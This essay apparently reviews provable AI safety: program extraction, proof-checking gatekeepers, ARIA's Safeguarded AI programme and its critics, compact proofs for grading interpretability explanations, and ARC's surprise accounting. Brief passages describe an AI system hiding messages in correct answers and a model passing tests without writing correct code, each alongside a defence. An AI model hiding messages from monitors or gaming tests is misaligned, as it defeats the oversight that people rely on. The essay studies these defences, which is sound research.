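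Another route is to extract what the network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Tegmark describes a small example he worked on with Ziming Liu. They trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time, to add binary numbers. An automated procedure then analyzed the network and produced a Python program that loops over the digits and carries when necessary. They translated the program into Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs, and proved that the algorithm adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers far outside the training data.

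The theorem in this example is about the program, so if the network made a rare mistake that the extraction didn't reproduce, the theorem would still be true and the program would still add correctly. The researchers therefore didn't have to bound the difference between the network and their explanation of it, the step where the compact proofs lost most of their accuracy. At worst, an explanation that leaves out part of the network makes the program perform less well, which anyone can measure by running it.

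The difficulty with extraction is that code may not be able to do what large networks do. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that networks are exceptional at learning but have no special advantage in execution, so a good program should perform just as well. Tegmark adds that most of a large language model's parameters probably store facts, which one could separate from the much smaller part that needs proofs. Binary addition is weak evidence for either claim, because people already knew a short program for it. Dalrymple and colleagues are more cautious and point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy for playing chess well. They suggest that in many domains, writing an understandable world model may be easier than extracting an understandable version of the AI system.

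The last route is a checking layer between the AI system and the world, which advocates call a gatekeeper. It requires a proof with every proposed action, blocks the action if the proof fails, and needs no interpretability. Ammann describes a defence against a system that hides messages in its correct answers. The gatekeeper requires a proof that the answer is correct and that no other answer is. The system can only give that answer or decline, so it controls at most one bit of information per use. The defence works only for problems with a single solution, or with so few solutions that the choice between them conveys little.

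Extraction and gatekeeping don't require a compact proof about a large model, and leading advocates of provable safety say they don't expect one. Ammann writes that she largely agrees with critics who call the weights of large models intractable. She adds that researchers working on guaranteed safe AI don't seek guarantees about such models. In a comment on her post, Omohundro agrees that verifying transformers directly is unlikely to be practical, and says this is why he and Tegmark turned to gatekeepers.

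### The argument from automation

Formal verification has always taken a lot of human labour. Tegmark and Omohundro say it took people "gargantuan effort" to verify seL4, a small operating-system core. Their optimism depends on AI doing this work instead. The argument has several premises, some much better supported than others.

**Finding a proof is a search problem, and AI is good at search.** A proof is a string of symbols. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with length, but checking whether one is a valid proof is quick. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to Go and chess, where AI systems learned to search huge trees of possible games. They report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in Metamath, a large library of formal mathematics, in 2020, and that a Meta system proved 82.6% in 2022. Ammann later reported that success rates on miniF2F, a set of formalised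 competition problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. These scores are old and understate what current systems can do.

The most recent evidence comes from ARIA, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds a programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple, who then directed it, said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He cancelled a plan to fund a team that would train specialised AI systems for the programme, because he expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis she published in May 2026, that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to produce in months. Her example is a model that rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own,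 a job that might take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. But she says the ability to verify software has not kept up with the ability to write it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. The premise that AI can help produce proofs looks strong for mathematics and moderately sized programs, but ARIA still treats it as an open question for the large, changing codebases that companies run.

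**Large proofs break into small ones.** Searching for a proof of length 2n takes up to 2²ⁿ attempts if there are two choices for each symbol. If the proof splits into two independent halves, the search takes up to 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ attempts. For n = 50, this reduces about 10³⁰ attempts to about 2 × 10¹⁵. Tegmark and Omohundro expect such splits to be common because good programmers build software from small components and have an argument in mind for why each one works. That is reasonable for code, but nobody had such an argument in mind for a trained network, and researchers have to discover whether it has components they can treat separately.

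**AI will interpret the networks too.** Extracting algorithms from large models has to be automated, because people can't do it by hand at that scale. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed a benchmark to measure progress, in which researchers train a network on data generated by a known algorithm, then ask an AI system to recover the algorithm from the network. Success would be encouraging, but it would only show that the method works on networks whose behaviour has a short description.

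**People can supply the specification and the world model.** Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to stay in charge of specifications, with AI assistance. Andrew Dickson argues that automation helps least with this part of the work. He accepts that AI will get better at proving theorems, but he thinks most of the difficulty comes earlier, in modelling the world and deciding what to prove. Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that AI assistants can draft parts of a model and find surprising counterexamples, much as they already help programmers. Her 2026 thesis suggests that both are partly right. It funds such assistants, but it also says that as proof search scales up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which humans then have to audit carefully.

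**All this will happen early enough.** Tegmark and Omohundro worry that a system may already have to be an AGI to turn all its own knowledge into code, which might be too late. As an alternative, they suggest having a separate AI system do the interpretability work. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training AI mathematicians that see only mathematics and computer science and interact only with a proof checker, so that they can become experts without learning much about the world. General-purpose models have since improved so quickly that ARIA no longer considers it worthwhile to fund specialised ones. That progress supports the first premise but weakens this one, because the tools for writing proofs now arrive together with the systems that were thought to need safeguards.

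### Costly to find, or not there to be found

Suppose every premise about search holds, and AI systems become better at finding proofs than any mathematician. They will then find short, tight proofs wherever such proofs exist. But for a given set of weights and a given bound, better search cannot change whether a short proof exists.

Tegmark and Omohundro note that it is often better to create a program and its proof together. If one version of the program resists proof, an AI system can write another that does the same job in a more orderly way. Developers don't have this freedom with a trained network, because training adjusted its weights to perform well, not to make proofs short. The bounds for the four-number transformer became much looser as the proofs got shorter, but we can't tell from this alone whether the researchers missed tighter short proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend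 bringing formal methods into training itself. This would give developers some influence over whether a proof exists for new networks, but it wouldn't help with those already in use.

Some sceptics doubt that safety proofs for powerful AI exist. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspects that the only AGI one could prove safe would be a fictitious one that needs infeasible amounts of computation. Its chapter on unprovability also includes the intuition that proving anything non-trivial about extremely complex systems is most likely impossible. Taken literally, this is false for a finite network, because checking every input would eventually settle the matter. The intuition may well be true of feasible proofs, but nobody has turned it into an argument that specifies how complex a system must be before such proofs become impossible.

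Ammann writes in her thesis that it may not be tractable to find an explicit proof that a neural network controlling a power grid keeps it stable. She proposes using a certificate instead, which is a mathematical object whose existence implies the property. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of a system a number that behaves like energy. The number is zero at the desired state and positive elsewhere, and it falls with every step the system takes. If such a function exists, the system must settle into the desired state. An AI system can propose a candidate function, which may itself be a neural network, and a checker confirms that its value falls everywhere in the relevant region.

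A certificate can show that a controller keeps a grid stable without explaining how the controller works. Certificates are therefore an alternative to mechanistic explanation as a source of short proofs, at least for properties like stability that concern a well-understood physical system. But the checker still has to prove something about the controller's output across the whole region, which remains hard for large networks. No comparable certificate is available for properties like honesty.

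### Dickson: proofs are about models

Dickson mainly objects that formal proofs concern symbols, while AI risks concern the world. He points out that no drone or DNA synthesis machine today comes with a proof that it cannot do harm, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money. Engineers did use formal verification for the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. But according to a passage Ammann quotes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the guarantee covered only the internal correctness of the onboard software. It gave no assurance about the physical landing, or even against a defective transistor in the lander's computer.

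Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature doesn't predict the precise value, and it can be correct without complete data about the starting conditions. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation because it allows everything that could happen and perhaps much that couldn't. She would add a monitor that compares observations with the model while the system runs and switches to a more conservative backup if they diverge.

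This answers the objection that the approach needs a perfect simulation of reality. It doesn't show that anyone can build a sound overapproximation that is tight enough to be useful, and neither does her own example, a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. The robot trained entirely in simulation, where three imaginary springs modelled the rubber on the bat well enough, but she acknowledges that this simplification has no certified error bound. She also concedes that existing verified systems are simpler than the ones she has in mind and took a lot of labour. Her case for going further depends on AI reducing that labour.

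The dispute is clearest for DNA synthesis. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus will harm people would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann replies that one only needs to rule out infection. For each protein the virus codes for and each protein on the surface of human cells, a computer would model a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius to check whether the pair could let the virus in. If no pair can, the virus can't infect anyone. Because the model is conservative, the test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann acknowledges that the test is beyond current capabilities, though it is a much smaller problem than simulating a body. Dalrymple and colleagues want their example of a safe synthesis system to also refuse sequences that could help produce toxins. Ammann's test doesn't cover this danger, because a toxin can do harm without a virus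 to carry it into cells.

Omohundro describes a more modest proposal in a comment on Ammann's post. He says that he and Tegmark assume a biosafety board supplies a list of permitted DNA sequences, and the proof shows only that the machine can't make anything else. They never proposed a machine that works out which DNA is safe, he says. A specification based on the list is about as easy to write as the one for the login screen. However, the paper by Tegmark and Omohundro also describes AI that would synthesise biochemical designs only if they were "provably safe for humans", so critics had some reason to read it as claiming more. With the list, the board makes the biological judgement and the proof protects that judgement from tampering, which is useful but far less than a proof of biological safety.

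Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann answers that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a system if the hardware is trustworthy. Her 2026 thesis still lists this as an open problem.

### Hatfield-Dodds: the difficulty has moved

Hatfield-Dodds is a maintainer of Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests software with random inputs. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he distinguishes between the properties people care about, the specification, the implementation and physical reality, and says that formal methods have trouble at each gap. He thinks guaranteed safe AI moves the problem rather than solving it, because developers then have to convince everyone that the world model matches the world. He would rather developers spent that time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

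Ammann replies that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so other people can inspect and dispute them. This is an advantage, particularly for regulators or rival governments that don't trust the developer. Dalrymple and colleagues add that specifications and verification methods could be reused for many AI systems, whereas thorough testing has to start again with each new model. But explicit assumptions can still be wrong, and Hatfield-Dodds's objection holds wherever they are harder to check than the AI system's behaviour.

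He also criticises the idea of deploying only verified tools in place of general AI. He doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the things machine learning does best. He thinks the arrangement is unstable, because anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be best and automatically carrying out the answer. Omohundro responds that the gatekeeper should be placed on the dangerous equipment, where it stops unproven actions whatever kind of system proposes them. That would help with DNA synthesisers and data centres if nearly all of them had gatekeepers, but it offers little protection against an AI system that does harm by talking to people.

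Commenting on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds wrote that he had attended the workshop where the paper took shape and had been offered co-authorship, but didn't believe its core claims. He complained that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, and to the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. He called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair to a proposal less than a year old. The complaint about shifting domains is stronger. The cases where a specification is easy to write, such as firewalls and login systems, are mostly not the ones that made people want guarantees about general AI, though securing them would limit what a hostile system could do.

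### What ARIA is now funding

ARIA's £59 million programme is the most substantial attempt to put these ideas into practice. It began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. In the thesis for its second phase, Ammann writes that the programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers.

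Both aims have changed. In November 2025, ARIA stopped the selection process for the machine-learning strand, which its funding calls page now lists as cancelled, and moved the £18 million set aside for it to tools for modelling and verification. It later dropped a planned funding round for applications in physical systems such as energy grids, though existing projects will run to completion. ARIA says that frontier AI advanced faster than it had projected, and that events had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann adds in her thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient. She has taken over as director from Dalrymple, who remains as technical adviser.

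The applications now centre on cybersecurity. Before the change, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet communications of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He also hoped that AI companies would train their models with the programme's open-source tools. A model can learn to pass a set of tests without writing correct code, but it is much harder to get incorrect code past a checker that requires a proof covering every case. The eight projects that ARIA has since chosen range from containing AI agents to protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices.

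## The view that proofs mainly test explanations of small models

Gross started working on compact proofs because he wanted proofs about neural networks. By 2025, he told Filan that proofs are very hard to get and that the project had "morphed" into a way of measuring how good an explanation is. On this view, the work can be useful even if nobody ever proves an accuracy bound for a frontier model, because researchers can already use proofs to find out which explanations of small networks are good. According to Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), a set of slides on the same research, people would want an automated pipeline for explaining models if AGI arrived tomorrow, and they would need a trustworthy score of explanation quality to run it.

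### Compression and correspondence

A proof tests an explanation in two ways. The tightness of the proof's bound measures correspondence, which means that the explanation describes what the network does. The length of the proof measures compression, which means that the explanation is simpler than the network and covers many inputs at once.

Either demand is easy to meet alone. Brute force achieves perfect correspondence without compression, and a vacuous bound achieves compression without correspondence.

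An explanation in plain English can sound right without corresponding to the network or compressing it much. Suppose a researcher says that a neuron detects dates. If the neuron also responds to prices, the description doesn't correspond to the network. If the description leaves out how strongly the neuron responds and what later layers do with the response, anyone predicting the output still needs the weights, so the description hasn't compressed much. Researchers often can't tell how bad such gaps are, and two groups can study the same network and publish different algorithms for it.

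### Two accounts of the same networks

This happened with networks that learn to combine permutations. The 120 ways to rearrange five items, together with the rule for combining them, form the group S5. The network receives two rearrangements, x and y, and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing y and then x. It has one hidden layer, and there are only 120² = 14,400 possible inputs.

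In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed that such a network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with every possible answer. In 2024, Stander and colleagues proposed an algorithm based on cosets. *Evaluating Explanations* says that the two mechanisms are inconsistent and that researchers had no systematic criteria for choosing between them.

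A coset here is a block of rearrangements that agree in one respect, such as the 24 that move the item in position 1 to position 5. According to the coset account, each neuron handles one block by adding two values. For the block above, one value depends only on which position x moves to position 5, and the other only on where y moves the item in position 1. If those are the same position, the combined rearrangement moves the item in position 1 to position 5, and the two values cancel. If they don't cancel, the neuron can become active and count against all 24 answers in the block, so the network finds the right answer by elimination.

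Wu and colleagues point out that this explanation has gaps. It doesn't specify the sum of the two values when the positions differ, and if that sum is often close to zero, the network will perform badly. It doesn't specify how much the neuron favours answers outside the block. It also omits the bias, a constant that the network adds to each answer's score, which turned out to be large.

Their own account fills these gaps. In the simplest case, the network assigns a number to each of the five positions and uses these numbers in every neuron. It has 25 neurons, one for every pair of positions. The neuron for "1 to 5" takes the number of the position that x moves to 5 and subtracts the number of the position that y moves 1 to. The network's nonlinear step, called ReLU, replaces a negative result with zero. A positive result counts against every answer that moves 1 to 5.

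One can check that this works. Any candidate answer moves five items, so five of these differences count against it. For the right answer, the positions match each time, so all five differences are zero and there is no penalty. For a wrong answer, some positions don't match, and if the numbers are all distinct, those positions give nonzero differences. The five differences always add up to zero, because each of the five numbers is added once and subtracted once, so at least one difference is positive and the answer loses points.

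Wu and colleagues describe the structure geometrically, as a set of points that the rearrangements shuffle among themselves, and call it a ρ-set. They prove that a single neuron's input values fit this description exactly when they fit both of the earlier ones. Each earlier group had therefore found something true about individual neurons, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine. The new account also explains why these networks learn one of two four-dimensional representations of S5 much more often than the other, which had been a puzzle. The common one needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100.

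### What the two verifiers returned

Wu and colleagues turned both accounts into verifiers, which compare the real network with an idealised one. Brute force takes time proportional to the number of neurons times 120³, and both verifiers reduce the 120³ factor to 120².

In the idealised ρ-set network, the right answer leads the closest wrong answer by the same amount on every input, so the verifier can check all 14,400 inputs by running that network once. It then spends most of its time bounding the distance to the real network. The coset verifier builds its idealised network by averaging each neuron's values within each coset, and it has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation doesn't specify. The right answer still leads, but the possible difference from the real network is much larger than that lead, so the verifier can't count any input as correct.

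Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. The ρ-set verifier proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, taking 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force. The coset verifier returned an accuracy bound of 0% in every experiment, even after they trained networks without a bias to give it a better chance. Because brute force is already so fast, these proofs are valuable for comparing the two explanations rather than for saving time.

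The 55 networks with bounds below 95% are the more interesting result. Brute force shows that the networks are essentially perfect at the task, so a low bound reflects a problem with the explanation rather than poor performance. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found 45 that don't fit their account. In some of these, the numbers assigned to the positions vary from neuron to neuron. These networks also have higher loss and larger weights, so training may have settled on a poor solution. In others, some of the pairs have no neuron. The 55 networks that do fit the account have an average bound of 91.7%. Since the average over all 100 is 50.4%, the 45 that don't fit must have bounds of about zero. About ten networks fit the account on inspection but still have bounds below 95%.

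All of the networks match both earlier descriptions, so neither could have revealed that some of the networks work differently. Wu and colleagues say they discovered this by trying and failing to prove bounds. This is the best evidence that proofs can improve research on small models. In the work on the four-number transformer, by contrast, the proofs added little to what the researchers already knew.

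### Addition as an integral

*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies the same standard to a layer that earlier researchers had left unexplained. The network is a one-layer transformer with fixed attention and a 512-neuron MLP. It adds two numbers on a 59-hour clock, so 40 + 30 gives 11.

Earlier work had shown that the network places each number at an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. It does this at several frequencies, meaning different spacings around the circle. The network then averages the two points, which gives a point in the direction of half the total angle, and the MLP has to double that angle. Researchers had confirmed that it does by running the layer on every input, but they didn't know how it does so.

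Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has a preferred input angle φ, and that the angle at which it contributes to the output is almost exactly 2φ. The neurons' preferred angles are spread around the circle. Adding up their contributions is therefore like adding the areas of thin rectangles under a curve, which is how one approximates an integral, and this integral has a known value:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π.

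Here a and b are the inputs, c is a candidate answer and k is the frequency. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum, so the integral gives the right answer the highest score.

Turning this into a proof requires a bound on the difference between the area of the rectangles and the true area. Yip and colleagues split the ReLU into a linear part, which is easy to handle separately, and an absolute-value part. The slope of the absolute-value curve never exceeds 2, so at a distance d from a neuron's preferred angle, the curve differs from the top of the rectangle by at most 2d. These differences add up to a bound that depends only on the widths and positions of the rectangles, so it is the same for every input. One pass through the neurons therefore bounds the error for all 59² inputs, in time that grows linearly with the size of the layer.

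The table gives the errors for the main network as a fraction of the integral's average size. A bound of 1 or more would be vacuous.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, by brute force | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proven bound on the error | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The bounds are 10 to 16 times the actual errors. The errors partly cancel where the rectangles are too crowded in one place and too sparse in the next, but the researchers know of no efficient way to account for this.

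A threshold of 1 also makes the result look better than it is. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks and computed bounds for the 100 in which the input and output frequencies of every neuron matched. In the 82% of cases where the actual errors were small, the median bound on the integration error was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive bound, which is also below 1. So understanding the integral roughly halves the bound. The theorem also covers only how well a formula approximates the MLP, not the accuracy of the whole network.

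The study did produce new knowledge. If two numbers sit at nearly opposite points on the circle, their average is close to zero and the main signal almost vanishes, so the formula above can't explain why the network still adds them correctly. Yip and colleagues traced the correct answers to a smaller component at twice the frequency, which supports the right answer where the main signal is weakest.

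### How proofs compare with ablation

Researchers usually test an explanation by intervening on the network. They use ordinary ablation and also causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces internal values with values from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. The explanation passes if the network performs about as well as before. These tests need only a sample of inputs, so unlike proofs, they work on large models.

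Passing intervention tests may be weak evidence that an explanation is correct. Stander and colleagues supported the coset account with a series of interventions on S5 networks. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, and the account passed again. But it can't be true of those networks, because 53 is prime and the group therefore has no cosets that a network could use.

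| Intervention | Accuracy on S5 (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Flip the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Flip the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The interventions have the same effects whether or not the network could be using cosets. Wu and colleagues conclude that interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it. With proofs, a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a vacuous bound is not strong evidence against it. They recommend using both methods.

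Interventions also don't measure simplicity. An "explanation" that lists all of a network's weights passes every test because it leaves out nothing that could be ablated. *Evaluating Explanations* addresses this problem by rating compact proofs, clustering, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis against a list of virtues from the philosophy of science. It calls a good explanation "hard to vary", meaning that no small change improves the balance of accuracy against complexity. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The paper criticises them because some of those features barely affect what the model does, so a researcher could change them without making the explanation worse. Proofs are harder to vary because an unnecessary part makes the proof longer without improving the bound.

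The paper rates compact proofs poorly on unification, the ability to explain several behaviours with the same parts. It also says that nobody has settled how to measure simplicity, and that proof length is only one candidate. The claim "the rest of the network doesn't matter" is simple to state, but verifying it can take an enormous amount of computation. Overall, the paper judges compact proofs favourably, though one of its two authors, Louis Jaburi, also worked on the group-operation proofs.

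### Can someone game the metric?

Gross's hope that even a powerful optimiser couldn't game proofs is partly justified, because a sound verifier never overstates accuracy. But an optimiser could still get a good score without providing what people wanted from an explanation.

A short, tight proof doesn't necessarily teach anyone anything. Gross told Filan that finding a reasonably sized proof is "understanding-complete", meaning it can't be done without understanding the network. Whether this is true depends on who has to understand the network. For example, the rank-one proofs about the four-number transformer used a pattern without relying on what it meant. An optimiser rewarded for short proofs would search for structure that helps a checker, and people may not be able to make sense of some of that structure.

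An explanation can also score well even if its proof took a lot of work to find, because proof length doesn't include that work. In a scheme that Gross describes for larger models, the proof includes the whole dataset rewritten in terms of features. Checking the proof could be much faster than running the model on every example, but whoever writes it has to run the model on every example first. That is acceptable for grading an explanation, but it would be little help to someone who wanted a guarantee because brute force took too much computation.

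The metric is hard to game once researchers have fixed the theorem and the checker, but they can distort a comparison between rival explanations much more easily before then. Someone has to translate each explanation into a verifier, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this step is informal. They wrote the verifiers for both their own explanation and the rival one, and they allow that some worst-case assumptions in the verifier for the rival explanation may have been stronger than necessary. They seem to have tried hard to represent it fairly, but a less careful team could make any competing explanation look vacuous by translating it badly. Researchers could also choose a property or a set of inputs that suits their explanation.

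### What a failed proof means

A vacuous bound may mean that the explanation is wrong, that it is true but leaves too much out, or that it is essentially complete but the small remainder is too hard to bound. All three seem to occur in these studies. In the group networks, most failures of the ρ-set verifier came from networks that work differently, while the coset account was partly true but still got a bound of 0%. In the addition networks, the integral account was accurate to within 5%, but the best available proof allowed an error of up to 70%.

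A failed proof is therefore a reason to look again at the network. Wu and colleagues could do this because their networks were small enough to inspect neuron by neuron and to run on every input. This dependence on small networks is a serious problem for anyone who wants to grade explanations of large models the same way. If the unexplained remainder is so large that every proof fails, good and bad explanations all score zero, and the metric can't rank them.

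### Uses beyond toy networks

Proof-based work has so far had only a modest influence on research into language models. Gross told Filan that its most useful lesson for other interpretability researchers was to look at the nonlinear parts of a network, which seem to be the hardest to compress. Researchers can apply this lesson without writing proofs.

The most concrete case is *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), for which Gross is a corresponding author. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it describes the activity of many layers with a single set of features. The paper shows how, in principle, to turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model it describes, so researchers would not have to write a new proof by hand for every model and task. The proof runs each feature through a layer separately and adds up the results. The sum is wrong wherever features affect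 one another, so the proof needs an error term. For an MLP neuron, the paper keeps only the feature with the largest effect and counts the others' contributions as error.

The resulting bounds are vacuous for a full model, though not for a single MLP layer. The error term is still useful because it measures how much features interact, and a crosscoder can be trained with a penalty that keeps it small. In a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the largest feature accounted for 30% of the total at a typical neuron. Training with the penalty raised this to 60%, with almost no loss in how well the crosscoder reconstructed the model's activity. When the researchers kept only the largest feature at each neuron in one layer, the penalised crosscoder retained 63% of its performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. They found a similar trade-off in the Pythia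 family of language models, across three orders of magnitude in size.

A stronger penalty that raised the largest feature's share to 80% increased reconstruction error by only 20%, but it halved how much of the model's performance the crosscoder recovered in the layer tested. Even without deleting any features, the reconstructions recovered over 90% of performance in the first layer but just 13% in the last. The experiments show that thinking about proofs can lead to a useful training penalty, but not yet that the penalty leads to better explanations of frontier models.

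Other researchers have kept the two demands but dropped the worst-case proof. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) score explanations by faithfulness and complexity, and base complexity on description length, the amount of information needed to write the explanation down. They restructure a model into simpler parts without changing the function it computes, so correspondence holds throughout and the remaining task is to compress. Kola Ayonrinde co-wrote both that paper and *Evaluating Explanations*, which treats compact proofs as the gold standard but describes scaling them to much larger models as an open problem.

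## The view that proof should give way to revisable estimates

If every proof about a network is vacuous, researchers can look for a better explanation or accept a standard weaker than proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has chosen the weaker standard. It supported the work of Gross and colleagues and agrees with them that shorter proofs better explain why a network performs well. But ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside their paper in 2024, calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal".

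ARC still wants to use knowledge of a network's internals to check that the network won't behave dangerously in situations nobody has tested, but it would accept a best guess that people can revise instead of a proof. It also gives up on people understanding the explanation. ARC expects a full explanation of a network to be a formal object, possibly as large and unreadable as the network itself, that an algorithm uses to predict the network's behavior.

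### Assume no structure until someone finds some

A proof must account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. To dismiss an interaction, the prover must show that no hidden pattern makes it matter. Proving that a pattern is absent is very hard, even in simple objects. For example, nobody has proved that each digit from 0 to 9 makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π in the long run. The same difficulty arises with cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their inputs so thoroughly that the outputs look random.

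We know of no pattern in the digits of π, so we treat them as random and guess that a tenth of them are zeros. This informal argument uses the presumption of independence, which Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu tried to make precise in a 2022 paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. ARC calls this kind of estimate a heuristic explanation. It is the best guess we can make without assuming any structure beyond what someone has pointed out.

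New information can overturn such an estimate. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a circuit that computes (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) on random true-or-false inputs. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so if we presume that the brackets are independent, we estimate that the circuit outputs TRUE 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of the time. Once we notice that x₂ appears in both brackets, we revise the estimate to the correct answer, 1/8, because the circuit outputs TRUE exactly when all three inputs are true. A new observation could tighten a proven bound but never contradict it. ARC hopes to reach reliable estimates by searching thoroughly for structure.

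Interpretability researchers already reason this way. ARC cites a circuit that Olah and colleagues found in a vision network, in which one curve-detecting neuron feeds a later one. To prove anything about the later neuron, one would have to rule out an "anti-early curve detector" elsewhere that cancels the signal. Researchers presume there isn't one unless somebody finds it.

While visiting ARC, Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic explanation of the four-number transformer. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. According to ARC, its estimates are much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proven bounds are. This is a modest success, because an estimate, unlike a lower bound, can exceed the true accuracy.

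### Counting surprise in bits

Proof length and tightness no longer apply once there is no proof, so ARC needs another way to grade explanations. It proposes surprise accounting, which asks how surprising a behaviour still is once we have the explanation. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. A coin landing heads carries 1 bit, and ten heads in a row carry 10. The score is:

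total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The first term counts how many times the explanation "worked out" for no apparent reason, or how many free choices it contains. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would be by chance, given only the explanation. Explanations with a lower total are better.

ARC works through the example of a circuit that takes eight true-or-false inputs and is built from AND, OR and NOT gates. Its top and bottom halves are each a tree of seven gates that reads all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The wiring looks random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE on every input anyone tries.

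There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each output is like a fair coin flip, so 256 TRUEs in a row carry 256 bits of surprise.

The final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Specifying this takes 1 bit, because the gate could as easily have been an AND. Each TRUE then takes only log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits, or about 106.25 bits over 256 inputs. The total is about 107.25 bits.

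**The NOT gates.** Each input to a gate in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one member of each pair has a NOT gate, and in every later layer, either both have one or neither does. The two halves therefore start with opposite signals. This opposition survives where a gate and its counterpart are of different types, one AND and one OR, but disappears on average where they are the same type. We haven't yet looked at the types, so we presume that each case is equally likely, and the correlation between the halves shrinks from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125 at the last gate. A negative correlation makes it less likely that both signals are false, which raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125. There are 15 pairs, so the pattern adds 15 bits to the 1 already used. The remaining surprise falls to about 91.17 bits, for a total of about 107.17.

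Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Specifying this takes 7 more bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, "not (a and b)" is the same as "(not a) or (not b)", so the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of them must be true, so the final OR gate must output TRUE, which leaves no surprise to explain.

| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
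|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Plus pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Plus pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The bits for the explanation correspond to proof length, and the bits left over correspond to how loose the bound is. Because both are in bits, they can be added into a single score. Gross and colleagues had no way to convert operations into percentage points of accuracy, so they could only compare proofs on a plot.

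Partial explanations also get partial credit. Knowing only that the final gate is an OR doesn't prove that the circuit outputs TRUE on any input, but it removes more than half of the surprise for a single bit. In the proofs about permutation networks, the coset account was partly true but received a bound of 0%, whereas a score in bits could in principle have given it some credit.

ARC knows that a better explanation of this circuit is unlikely, because ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and deriving the bottom half from it. If every gate had been random, a circuit of this shape would have had the full pattern with probability 1 in 2²³, about one in eight million. The total surprise thus equals the amount of selection that went into the circuit. ARC proposes this match as a general test. When an explanation's total surprise equals the optimisation that produced the behaviour,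 there is no reason to expect a better explanation. In a neural network the optimisation is training, so the test requires some account of how the network was trained.

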